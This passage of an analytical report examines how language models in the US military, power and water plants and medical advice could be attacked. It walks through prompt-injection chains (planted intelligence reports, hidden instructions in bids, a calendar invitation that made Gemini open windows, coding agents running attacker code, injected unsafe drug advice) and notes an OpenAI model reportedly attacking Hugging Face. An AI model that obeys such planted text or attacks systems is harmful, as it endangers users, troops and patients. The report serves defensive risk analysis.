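Meta had the heaviest legal duties, because intruders had probably entered accounts containing personal data. It notified state attorneys general on June 5, five days after discovering the breach, and gave June 19 as the date for notifying users. According to the Maine filing, Meta did not offer users identity theft protection, which companies sometimes pay for after a breach. Electronic notices are cheap to send, so notification probably cost the company little beyond lawyers' and engineers' time.

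The breach also led Meta to withdraw the assistant, less than three months after launching it. This protected accounts but took help away from people who were locked out. Victims of the hack told 404 Media that they could not reach a human for help. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, got her account back in five to ten minutes, but her experience may not be typical, since few users have her expertise or contacts.

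Meta's shares fell more than 5% after the news, Reuters reported. This is the largest figure attached to any of these cases, but one of the least reliable as a measure of cost. Investors were already worried about Meta's plan to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure, and a share price can recover within days. If the breach contributed to the fall, it probably did so by making investors doubt Meta's wider plan to automate its services, since 20,225 accounts are a tiny fraction of Instagram's users.

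Users who sue Meta may find it hard to win compensation. In January 2026, before the breach came to light, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action by Facebook users whose accounts hackers had taken over. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the users had failed to identify a promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken, though the judge allowed them to amend their complaint. Instagram's users could point to a more specific failure, because Meta has admitted in writing that its software sent reset links to the wrong people. They would still have to show that this broke a legal duty to them, and proving a loss may be difficult because Meta does not know what the intruders read.

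## What could an adversary reach through language models in the armed forces?

A military language model may hold technical data about weapons or summarise the reports that commanders use to choose targets. The attacker may be a foreign intelligence service with years to prepare. An adversary could try to mislead a commander with planted text, extract controlled information from an assistant, or cause an agent that defends a network to disrupt it. The possible effects of each attack depend on what the model can read and do, which varies widely between the systems now in use.

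### What is in use

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened a site called GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its staff commercial language models. The site is meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Google's Gemini was the first model on the site, and versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026. The department expects staff to use ChatGPT for unclassified work that involves many documents, such as planning, policy, logistics and administration.

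Officials' figures for how many people use the site differ somewhat. In June, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop (2026)). By July the total was almost 1.7 million, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley (2026)). In September, Michael's deputy James Mazol also gave a total of 1.7 million, but said only about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day after that report, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham (2026)) gave a higher figure, so Mazol may have been repeating an old total. His estimate of heavy users is more relevant to security, because people who use the site daily are the most likely to put many documents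 into it.

Staff have also used GenAI.mil to build what the Department of War calls agents. A senior official counted 100,000 earlier in the year, and the department says staff deployed hundreds of thousands in the site's first six months. Most are probably saved instructions and files for repeated tasks, not agents that can act on other systems. In September, an unnamed official complained in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox and had no API, which would let other software use a model. The official also said that building agents on the site was impossible, and that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a commercial model.

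Commercial models also run on the department's classified networks, about which less is public. One system that uses them is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the US had gone to war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. He did not say what part, if any, language models played in the strikes.

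Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis tools, according to Croxton (2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), and the Marine Corps began to expand its access to Maven in October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Mazol said that the department would also extend the leading commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programs, which limit information to a small group of people with clearance.

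Other countries have also adopted language models for military use. In Ukraine, Palantir supplied a phone app with a built-in language model, and soldiers type questions into it to get current information from the battlefield (Freestone, *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre). Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which helped choose targets in Gaza and often come up in the same debate, are poor evidence about the security of language models because they are not built on general-purpose models of this kind (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, *Mind the Gap*, 2024).

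### What IL5 accreditation covers

All three models on GenAI.mil have passed Impact Level 5 (IL5), the Defense Department's cloud authorisation for sensitive but unclassified data. The department uses impact levels to decide whether a cloud service is safe enough to store and process a given kind of information. They mainly cover where data is stored and who can access it.

An officer who pastes a personnel file into a public chatbot gives it to a company that isn't approved to hold it. Khlaaf and colleagues report that Craig Martell, of the department's digital and AI office, compared typing something into a public AI tool to publishing it. GenAI.mil addresses this problem by keeping the file in an environment that the department has approved.

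A file handled at IL5 can still contain untrustworthy text. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in a bid, and a contracting officer uploads the bid and asks for a summary. The service stores the bid securely and shows it only to authorised people, but the model still reads the instruction. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department tested ChatGPT's security for months before approving it. However, no test of a product can guarantee that every document people later give it is trustworthy.

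A second gap is that a generative model could combine unclassified facts into a classified answer, as Pentagon officials have warned (Cody, 2026, *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*). Intelligence services have always pieced secrets together this way, but it takes them time. An intruder with a stolen GenAI.mil account could ask the model to do it, and the answer might be too sensitive for the system that produced it.

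### How a planted report could reach a commander

For an adversary to convince a commander that an armoured unit has left a town, five things must happen. Some are demonstrated, meaning someone has shown them working on a real or comparable system. Others are plausible, because the parts exist but nobody has publicly shown them working together in a military system. The last is conjectural, because it depends on how people would behave in a war.

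1. The adversary publishes posts and articles reporting that the unit has left, in places where intelligence staff or their software collect open-source material. This is demonstrated. The Pravda network alone published millions of articles in 2024.
2. A military system passes the material to a language model. This is plausible. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a defence contractor, Primer Technologies, that advertised software for turning open-source material into targeting reports automatically. An advertisement does not prove that anyone used it for real targets.
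3. The model repeats the claim as fact, or obeys a hidden instruction to leave out reports that contradict it. Both are demonstrated, but only on commercial models.
4. An analyst passes on the summary without checking what it was based on. This is plausible.
5. The commander moves troops or orders a strike because of it. This is conjectural.

A filter that looks for hidden instructions would not catch a false report, just as it would not catch other poisoned documents. Khlaaf and colleagues also list older problems with open sources, including misinformation campaigns and deliberate military deception, that make these sources unreliable for tactical decisions even without a language model.

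Armies have long deceived each other's analysts, but language models change this in at least two ways. First, a summary removes many of the clues an analyst would use to judge a source, such as an unfamiliar website, odd phrasing or twenty accounts that posted within a minute of each other. Second, an adversary can test an attack in advance. The military versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are adapted from commercial models that anyone can rent, so an adversary can revise a planted text until the commercial version summarises it as intended. The military version may respond differently, but many of the attacks in Gray Swan's competition worked on several companies' models, so an attack that works on the commercial version probably has a fair chance of working on the military one.

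Text written by an adversary could reach a classified network even if the network is cut off from the internet. Maven is useful because it combines data from many sources, and if those include open-source reports, the adversary's text can enter through an approved channel. The adversary doesn't need to get any data back out, because a false summary does damage once somebody believes it.

The best protection is that intelligence staff normally use more than one kind of source. Satellite images or intercepted messages could show that the unit is still in the town, and an adversary would find it much harder to fake those as well. It is less clear how much time staff have to compare sources. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days means about 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. Many teams work in parallel, and a target may have been on a list for months before the strike, so the average is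 weak evidence of how long anyone spent on a particular one. But at that pace, it would be tempting to accept a plausible summary without checking it against other sources.

Freestone recommends that the Australian Army use language models for low-stakes tasks such as summarising, querying and translating, and not for tasks that require a high degree of trust or autonomous decisions. This is a sensible general rule, but the stakes of a summary depend on who reads it. A model can do little harm by summarising the rules on annual leave, but when it summarises reports of enemy movements, it is already influencing a high-stakes decision.

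### How an assistant could give away controlled information

Stealing information through GenAI.mil would require an adversary to get text in and data out.

1. Somebody gives the assistant a file that contains the adversary's instructions. This is plausible, because bids, CVs, foreign news articles and letters from the public all come from outside.
2. The assistant can also read controlled information. Official descriptions put this beyond doubt, since IL5 exists to allow it. The department is also connecting GenAI.mil to GAMECHANGER, a search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents.
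3. The assistant follows the hidden instructions. This is demonstrated on commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot in the EchoLeak attack.
4. The information reaches the adversary. For GenAI.mil this is conjectural.

The fourth step is the weak point if the official who spoke to Vincent was right that GenAI.mil could not send email or connect to other software in September. The official wanted those abilities, and other officials intend to provide more of them. When the department announced the military version of ChatGPT, it said it would add features over time.

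An assistant that cannot send messages could still leak information if a careless user sends what it drafts. A contracting officer might ask it to compare several bids and write a letter to an unsuccessful bidder, whose document contains a hidden instruction to explain the decision by quoting the winner's prices. If the officer skims the draft and sends it, the bidder learns its rival's prices. The email worm spread in much the same way. Nobody has publicly shown this attack working on GenAI.mil, but it uses only functions that the site is built to provide.

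Cody is more worried about users than about hidden instructions. He cites research finding that people often disclose more to conversational software than to other people or in questionnaires, and he recalls that players of the video game *War Thunder* repeatedly posted restricted military documents online to win arguments about weapons. Saved projects and uploaded files accumulate with daily use of an assistant, making each account more valuable to a thief. This is an opinion piece, and the disclosure research was not about soldiers on a work system. The point about accumulated files is still sound and does not depend on unusually bad behavior.

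The department is also starting to use AI to decide how it protects information. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a pilot, announced in October, that covers classification and the handling of sensitive material. According to the memo behind it, outdated procedures cause "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission, so the pilot may well solve real problems. But if someone tricked the model into marking a secret document as unclassified, many more people could read it, even though the model had sent no messages. An insider could easily add text to a secret document for this purpose, though an outsider rarely could. This risk is conjectural, and it would be small if a person had to confirm every decision to lower a document's classification.

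Some military tools already limit what an assistant can reach. According to Defense News, the Army awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, which lets users choose which Army data each commercial model can read and keeps that data separate from prompts and outside sources. Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit, compared a hijacked model under such limits to an insider locked in one room. The comparison is good as long as the model can't reach everything the user needs for a day's work, but users who find the limits inconvenient have a reason to loosen them.

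### Models shared among allies

Allied countries might one day use federated learning to train a language model together without showing each other their data. Each country trains a copy of a shared model on its own documents and sends only the changed parameters to a server. The server combines the changes and distributes a new version, and the cycle repeats. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways a hostile or compromised member could abuse this arrangement.

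If several countries train a shared language model, a hostile member could ask it many carefully designed questions to extract secrets that the others had put into the training data, such as missile locations. It could benefit from the model while withholding its own useful data. It could also alter the model to make it misjudge a particular region or weapon, or train its own copy on false information that would then spread to the other members.

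Lee and colleagues call all four prompt injection, but the term fits them poorly. The questions are meant to extract training data, withholding data is a breach of trust, and the other two depend largely on poisoned training data or parameters. The distinction affects the remedy, because filtering the model's prompts would not fix poisoned parameters. In the simplest scheme, where the server averages ten countries' versions with equal weight, one country's change to a parameter has only a tenth of its original effect. A hostile member could exaggerate its changes to compensate, but the other members could then look for suspiciously large contributions.

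Extracting secrets is the most worrying of the four scenarios. Countries would choose federated learning because it lets each keep its own documents, but this offers limited protection if the shared model has memorised passages from them. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered training data from models just by querying them. The usual military protections also help less here, since the attacker is already a member of the alliance or has broken into a member's systems. All four scenarios are still conjectural. Lee and colleagues did not test them, and they describe the US military as only exploring federated learning with allies and others.

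### Project Griffin and the agents that defend a network

The Army wants AI agents that can respond to intruders faster than people can. In August 2026, under a pilot called Project Griffin, it asked companies to propose a system named the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). According to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026), the agents would take in data from the Army's many network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. Officials are concerned about the cost of tokens, which implies that at least some of the agents would run on language models.

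The agents would act on the network indirectly, by sending commands to security tools that already control it, such as Microsoft Defender or Tychon, a program for managing computers on a network. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would work with a human operator and "perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

An adversary could turn a network defence agent against its own network in two ways, one of which is prompt injection. Sensors record text that intruders choose, such as the username in a login attempt, so an intruder can put words in front of the agent without having broken in. This is demonstrated whenever a log records a mistyped username. The AI Now Institute showed in July 2026, with two commercial coding agents, that an agent inspecting hostile material for security purposes can follow instructions in it. A network defence agent would plausibly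 have the same weakness.

The other way is to make innocent computers look infected, which requires no instructions to the agent. For example, the intruder can send suspicious traffic that appears to come from those computers, and the agent cuts them off because that is its job. This resembles making a lawful post look forbidden to a content moderator. Older software that blocks traffic automatically can make the same mistake, but an agent that can take more kinds of action could do more damage.

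In both cases, the final step is conjecture. No attacker is widely known to have provoked a language model into disrupting the network it was defending, either in a test or in a real incident. An adversary would also want the disruption to come at a particular moment, such as the start of an attack elsewhere, and would need the provocation to work on the first or second attempt.

The Army has considered that the agents could go wrong. It wants IRON to distinguish real threats from false alarms, and it asks for four controls over what the agents do.

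| Control | What the Army asks for | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | A complete, automatic record of every action | Cause damage before anyone reads the record |
| Confidence thresholds | Limits that administrators can set and adjust, and that determine the level of response | Supply false evidence that makes the agent more confident |
| Undo function | A way to reverse the commands that the agents sent | Benefit from the time during which computers were cut off |
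| Kill switch | A way to stop pending autonomous actions within seconds | Provoke staff into switching off their own defences |

The thresholds are useful against honest mistakes but less so against deception. An agent that is unsure of its evidence can ask a person or take a mild action, but an attacker tries to make the evidence convincing, and an agent that believes it will report high confidence.

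The kill switch is fast, but staff first have to realise that something is wrong. If an agent cuts off *r* computers a second, staff take *t* seconds to notice and the switch takes *s* seconds to work, the number of computers lost is

N = r × (t + s).

Suppose the agent disconnects ten computers a second, staff notice after two minutes, and the switch takes five seconds to stop it. The agent disconnects 1,250 computers, 1,200 of them before anyone touches the switch, so a faster switch would save at most 50. Slowing the agent down or noticing sooner could save many more, but a slower agent gives up some of the speed the Army wants.

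The undo function can limit how long the disruption lasts, especially if the network keeps a route open for the commands that reconnect computers. The kill switch leaves staff in a harder position because the sensor data goes back to human analysts, who cannot keep up with it. The Army started the project for that reason. An adversary who wants the network undefended for an hour may succeed whether the agents break it or staff turn them off.

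Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, asked companies to help deploy agents without increasing the Army's attack surface, and warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". He also called the July incident in which an OpenAI model attacked the company Hugging Face a "reality check", pointing out that nobody had intended it, whereas an adversary would be trying to cause harm. His remarks are better evidence than most outside warnings because he wants to buy agents and has no interest in making them look dangerous.

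### The argument for keeping agents out

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has made the fullest case against using commercial models in military systems. *Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper she wrote with colleagues, argues that armed forces normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into a system and who worked on it. Developers of commercial models cannot provide this, because they train on enormous amounts of web text and employ many contractors to label data and rate answers. An adversary could interfere with either, and the military would have no way to find out. The paper also quotes the Navy's chief information officer, who had written that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

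Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that the armed forces consider building separate models without commercial sources. They admit that such models would still make errors and could leak their training data. The models would also still read text from outside, so separating them would reduce the risk of a backdoor much more than the risk of prompt injection. In a later paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that language models should have to meet the same established risk thresholds as other defence systems.

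In July 2026, Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov added an experiment called "Friendly Fire". They asked coding agents to check an open-source program for security flaws, a common use for such agents. Instructions hidden in the program's files made the agents run the attacker's code on the user's computer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The Hacker News explains that the researchers used standard installations, but in a mode that lets the agent approve its own commands.

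The AI Now Institute concluded that organisations should not use AI agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, or if people use its output to make security or safety decisions. It argues that requiring a person to approve each action would not be enough, because people under time pressure tend to trust the machine and stop reading what they approve.

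The experiment is strong evidence about agents that read files an adversary wrote and can run any command. Such agents are open to this attack, including those in military software. The experiment is weaker evidence about IRON, which would apparently send a limited range of commands to existing security tools. If hijacked, IRON could disconnect the wrong computer but might not be able to run an intruder's program. The institute's advice would still rule out IRON, because it would have access to security-critical systems.

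Some of the broader claims go too far. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing models. But in Gray Swan's later competition, attacks that had worked on one weak model never worked on the most resistant one. The institute also treats all models as unable to tell untrusted data from safe instructions, but an army would face less risk from a model that obeys one hidden instruction in a thousand than from one that obeys one in ten, even if neither is safe enough to control a weapon.

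The last item in the institute's advice is also very broad. Most intelligence work is meant to inform decisions about security, so the advice would rule out agents that read foreign news for an analyst, even if they could only write summaries. A commander would lose a lot of useful work to avoid a risk that an analyst with time to check the sources could often catch.

### The military's replies

Closed networks, the most familiar defense, are effective against theft because a hijacked assistant cannot send anything out. They protect much less against planted reports, and a network that language model agents are defending has, by definition, some contact with intruders.

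Another reply is that people make the important decisions. Stanley presents AI as a way to help leaders make better decisions faster. The institute's warning about tired or hurried reviewers is hard to dismiss here, because speed is the main benefit officials claim. A person with a few seconds to approve disconnecting a computer can't investigate the evidence and can only decide whether to trust the agent. Human approval is much more useful for rare, slow decisions, such as whether to declassify a document.

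Officials also warn against falling behind. Pugh said the Army would be at a disadvantage if it did not match its adversaries' use of AI. Stanley has said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", although he was talking about calls to slow AI development in general. The best evidence comes from a Virginia National Guard exercise with power utilities and other essential services, reported by Defense News. An AI system attacked the networks while a team of people defended them. The organisers left the attacker's traffic unencrypted so the defenders could see everything it did, but the AI still defeated them. Andre Slonopas, a member of the Guard, concluded that people cannot counter an attacker that fast.

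This evidence comes from one participant's account of one exercise. It supports the case for defences that act automatically, but it does not show that the defender has to be a language model that reads text from the attacker. A conventional program that blocks an account after repeated failed logins is also fast, and an attacker cannot use text to persuade it to act differently. Language models may be better at recognising unfamiliar attacks, but the Army would need to find out how much better before it could judge whether the extra exposure was worth accepting. The argument from speed is even weaker for paperwork. An hour's delay to a travel form does little military harm, so there is less reason to hurry new connections and permissions into GenAI.mil.

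Former officials who warn about these attacks often sell protection against them. Caspi, who said that a prompt injection was like having a spy in the ranks, co-founded a security firm. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, founded Ask Sage and says that his company has stopped many attacks from China. Their commercial interests are a reason to be cautious about how urgent they make the problem sound. But the findings of researchers without such interests, who studied commercial products, agree with Caspi's main recommendation to limit what a hijacked assistant can reach.

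### Has anyone attacked a military language model successfully?

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a successful hostile attack on a military language model. Cody, one of the sharper critics of GenAI.mil, wrote in September 2026 that its introduction had not yet led to a catastrophic breach. Chaillan claims that a contractor was attacked, but says all the attacks failed. The Virginia exercise was a simulation in which AI was the attacker, not the target.

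The lack of reports is weak reassurance. GenAI.mil is a year old and, as of September, lacked some of the connections that make commercial assistants easy to exploit, so its record is little evidence of how it would fare with them. Staff who corrected a false statement in an intelligence summary could also mistake it for an ordinary model error and might never ask whether an adversary had planted it. Meta had to disclose the Instagram breach, but an army that discovered a hijacked model on a classified network would have good reason to keep quiet, because the adversary would learn from an announcement that the attack had worked.

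## What could an attacker reach through language models in power, water and medical systems?

The agents the US Army wants for network defence could cut computers off from a network. In a power station or waterworks, computers operate pumps, valves and switches, so an attack on them can have physical effects. These computers are operational technology (OT), which means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. OT also covers the fire controls and door locks in ordinary buildings, including hospitals.

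### Where the models sit

Engineers often use a scheme called the Purdue model to describe an industrial network in levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, and the controllers that run them are at level 1. Operators' screens and control software are at level 2, site-wide systems such as databases of past readings are at level 3, and the company's office networks are at levels 4 and 5.

Language models are typically used on the office levels, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. Some work on data exported from the plant. The lower levels mostly use other kinds of machine learning, such as programs that use sensor readings to predict when a generator will fail.

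| Use of a language model | Usual location | Evidence of use | What a hijacked model could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance advice | Office network | Official guidance describes it, without figures | Which repairs staff schedule |
| Technical and compliance documents | Office network | Researchers describe tools in use | Records that engineers later rely on |
| Security assistants | Alongside network monitoring tools | On sale since June 2026 | Which threats analysts investigate |
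| Alarm summaries | Control room | Mainly research papers | What operators look at first |
| Operator assistants | Control room | Mainly research papers and simulators | Operators' decisions, and the commands some assistants propose |

There appear to be no public figures on how many plants use any of these. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring its security. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial networks. Dragos also sells EmberAI, an assistant that answers security analysts' questions about plant equipment and network activity. Analysts still make the final decision, according to SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026).

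*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes an assistant for control-room operators of a transmission grid and cites several others, including one for alarms. No power or water company appears to have said publicly that it lets a language model send commands to its equipment. Researchers favour designs in which the model proposes an action and conventional software or a person decides whether to carry it out.

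The connection between office and plant therefore matters more than the model's location. If the plant only sends copies of its data to the office, a hijacked model in the office cannot send anything back to the plant. If the model can log in to plant systems to fetch the data itself, an attacker may be able to use the same connection. CISA also notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so replacing a piece of equipment could connect a plant to the internet.

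### The December 2025 guidance

The nine agencies, from seven countries, list prompt injection among the risks and say that attackers could manipulate AI systems to bypass safety measures. They also warn that collecting a plant's data in one place for an AI system helps an intruder plan a more precise attack. Most of the other risks they list can arise without an attacker. Models become less accurate as a plant changes, false alarms distract operators, and staff who rely on AI may forget how to run equipment by hand.

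The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions, by which they mean decisions about the physical safety of people and property. They advise against it because the models are unreliable and can make up facts, so the advice would still apply if somebody solved prompt injection.

The guidance does not rule out language models that advise operators, but it recommends keeping a person involved wherever AI actively controls equipment, and being able to return to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends moving data out of the plant without giving the AI system permanent access to the plant. The agencies want operators to be able to switch off AI features that suppliers build into their products.

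Advice and decisions are hard to keep separate in practice. If an operator accepts every recommendation during an emergency, the model is in effect making the safety decisions, even if the procedure assigns them to the operator. The agencies suggest training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or the sound and feel of a machine. This protects better than an "approve" button, because controlling the model's text does not let an attacker change how a pump sounds.

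All of this is voluntary, and no binding US rule on language models in plants appears to have followed. In October 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency published further guidance, but it is also voluntary and deals with how AI developers isolate models during tests (Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The same month, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, asked CISA for binding rules on OT that federal agencies own (Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). The group's later report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

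### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Language models already operate physical equipment in people's homes. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) controlled a boiler, windows and lights with the same calendar attack that streamed video from a victim's camera. These were among 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini assistants. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and homes.

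The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. Gemini's calendar agent read the instructions in the invitation's title and passed them to the main model.

Google had tried to prevent agents from starting one another by letting only the main model start them. The calendar event's title got around this with an instruction for the main model to wait until the user typed something like "thanks" and then call the agent that controls the home. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the calendar, the windows opened.

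Nassi and colleagues rated how likely each attack was by averaging six scores from 0 to 3. By their criteria, opening the windows scores 3 for needing only ordinary equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the victim, 3 for preparation time and 2 for how little the user has to do:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5.

The researchers called any score of 2.4 or more "very likely". With their proposed defences, the average fell to 7/6, or about 1.2, which they called "unlikely". These scores measure how easy an attack is to attempt. The researchers did not report how many attempts failed, so nobody can compare their success rate with those from Gray Swan's competition.

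The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google then made Gemini ask for confirmation before risky actions such as controlling devices, and improved its filters for hidden instructions and suspicious links. It reran the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes, but its statement gives no success rates. Confirmation should work well here, since a person who has just asked about meetings will probably be suspicious of a prompt to open a window. It would work less well in a control room where operators confirm actions all day.

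The experiment shows that a stranger's text can make a commercial assistant move a physical object. It is weak evidence that the same attack would work on a power station. The assistant can open an apartment window directly, whereas a command to industrial equipment normally has to pass other controls first.

### Injection into medical advice

A model that gives medical advice can harm a patient without controlling any equipment. Lee, Jun and colleagues tested this in 216 simulated conversations in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025). They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times on each of three small commercial models, both with and without an injection.

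In each conversation, a patient described a problem and asked for treatment. The researchers' software added hidden text to that request, and the attack succeeded if the model's next recommendation was the unsafe treatment. Some injections used the patient's details to promote red ginseng or an opioid. Injections for the most dangerous drugs cited invented guidelines and studies.

The injection attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), while the models gave unsafe advice in four of the 108 conversations without an injection. The attacks succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and 30 times out of 36 against Claude 3 Haiku. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the models still gave the unsafe advice after the patient asked about safety.

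The paper reports 33 successes out of 36 for the most dangerous scenarios and 42 out of 45 for the next category. These results seem to be swapped, because the paper lists five scenarios in the most dangerous category, which makes 45 trials. Both rates are above 90%.

The researchers then tried to make three leading models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. They succeeded in all five attempts with GPT-5, all five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few attempts, the true success rates could be much lower, since an attack that works 55% of the time would succeed five times in a row about once in 20. All three models are more than a year old, and the laboratories report that newer ones resist injection much better, though not in tests of medical advice.

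In this second test, malicious code in the patient's browser changed the message before the model received it. Code with that much access could also change the answer on the patient's screen without manipulating the model. The study is therefore better evidence that models rely on fake medical research in their input than that attacking patients this way is practical. Documents and scans are more plausible routes, because they come from elsewhere and patients and doctors have reason to give them to the model. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* considers instructions hidden in images and in the data attached to them.

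No clinicians took part in the conversations, so the results do not show how often a doctor or nurse would catch the bad advice. If a chatbot tells a patient to take thalidomide, a prescriber or pharmacist can still refuse to supply it. Red ginseng sounds less alarming but may be the more realistic danger, because patients can buy it without anyone's approval. The ginseng attacks succeeded in all 45 attempts, and the advice persisted in 41 of them. One of the ginseng scenarios concerned cancer treatment, where a patient who relied on ginseng could come to serious harm.

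### What has to go wrong before anyone gets hurt

For injected text to cause physical harm in a plant, the model has to read it and produce the output the attacker wants. Software or a person then has to act on that output, the plant's protective equipment has to let the action through, and nobody must reverse it in time. The probability of harm is

P = p_read × p_follow × p_act × p_pass × p_late,

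where each term is the probability of that step if all the earlier ones have happened. If any term is zero, the attack fails. The tests of models mostly measure p_follow. In the apartment, p_pass was in effect 1, because nothing checked whether opening the window was a good idea.

An attacker has fewer chances to insert text into an alarm system than into an inbox, since an alarm usually consists of a code, a time and a reading. Logs and documents can hold more of an attacker's text. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers an attacker without a password who sends traffic to a company's public servers, which puts the attacker's words in security logs that a model summarises. The model has no tools, but a summary that leaves out the intrusion can delay the response.

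Hidden text in a supplier's documents could take longer to cause harm. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) examines attacks on models that turn industrial documents into new technical and compliance records, and found no earlier research that dealt with this directly. For example, a hidden instruction might make a model record too high a pressure limit for a valve. An engineer could rely on that record months later, when no one remembers that a model wrote it.

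Network separation reduces p_act. If the network link only carries data out of the plant, a model in the office cannot send commands to a controller, whatever an attacker tells it. But an engineer can still read the model's advice and carry it into the control room, so separation stops commands much more reliably than false information.

Interlocks reduce p_pass. An interlock is a device or program that blocks a dangerous action regardless of who ordered it, for example by preventing a pump from starting while a valve is closed. If it relies on its own sensor and fixed logic, an attacker can't manipulate it with text. But it protects only against the dangers its designers anticipated, and it often works by shutting equipment down, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to cut off a town's power.

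An interlock or other check also loses much of its value if it uses the same false data as the model. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested this on a simulated local power grid with 26 solar installations. In each of 1,654 cases, someone asked to let some of the installations produce more power, which raises the voltage. In simplified form, the software approved a request if

v + Δv ≤ 1.05,

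where v is the current voltage as a multiple of its normal value and Δv is the predicted rise. Suppose the voltage is really 1.045 and the rise will be 0.01. The total is 1.055, so the software should refuse. If an attacker falsifies the solar installations' data so that the software calculates a current voltage of 1.035, the total is 1.045 and the software approves. A language model that reads the same data will agree, and its agreement adds nothing.

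With such false data, a check that included a standard test for bad readings still approved 95% of unsafe requests. Xia's alternative, which also used readings from customers' electricity meters that the attacker did not control, approved 3.1%. But it refused 22% of safe requests, and attacks designed against it got 20% of unsafe requests approved. All the requests were chosen to be close to the limit, so these rates would not apply to a grid's everyday decisions.

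Xia also had Claude models propose the actions. They usually compared the data with the meters without being told to, but a planted note led them to approve unsafe requests. An external check that the models could not overrule blocked nearly all of those approvals.

In *NRT-Bench* (2026), five language model agents run a simulated nuclear control room without such independent checks, while an attacker sends them messages and adjusts the attack after each turn. The benchmark counts harm only when the simulated plant loses a critical safety function, and Xia reports that attackers caused such losses. The result supports the agencies' advice on safety decisions, but a real plant that followed that advice would not put five models in charge.

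Manual control reduces p_late if staff can still use it. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, every security chief who answered expected their plant to keep running after attackers had compromised its office systems (Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). The 696 practitioners in the main survey, a larger group who would have to do the work, were less confident. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, 34% said they partly could, and 40% did not know. Also, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

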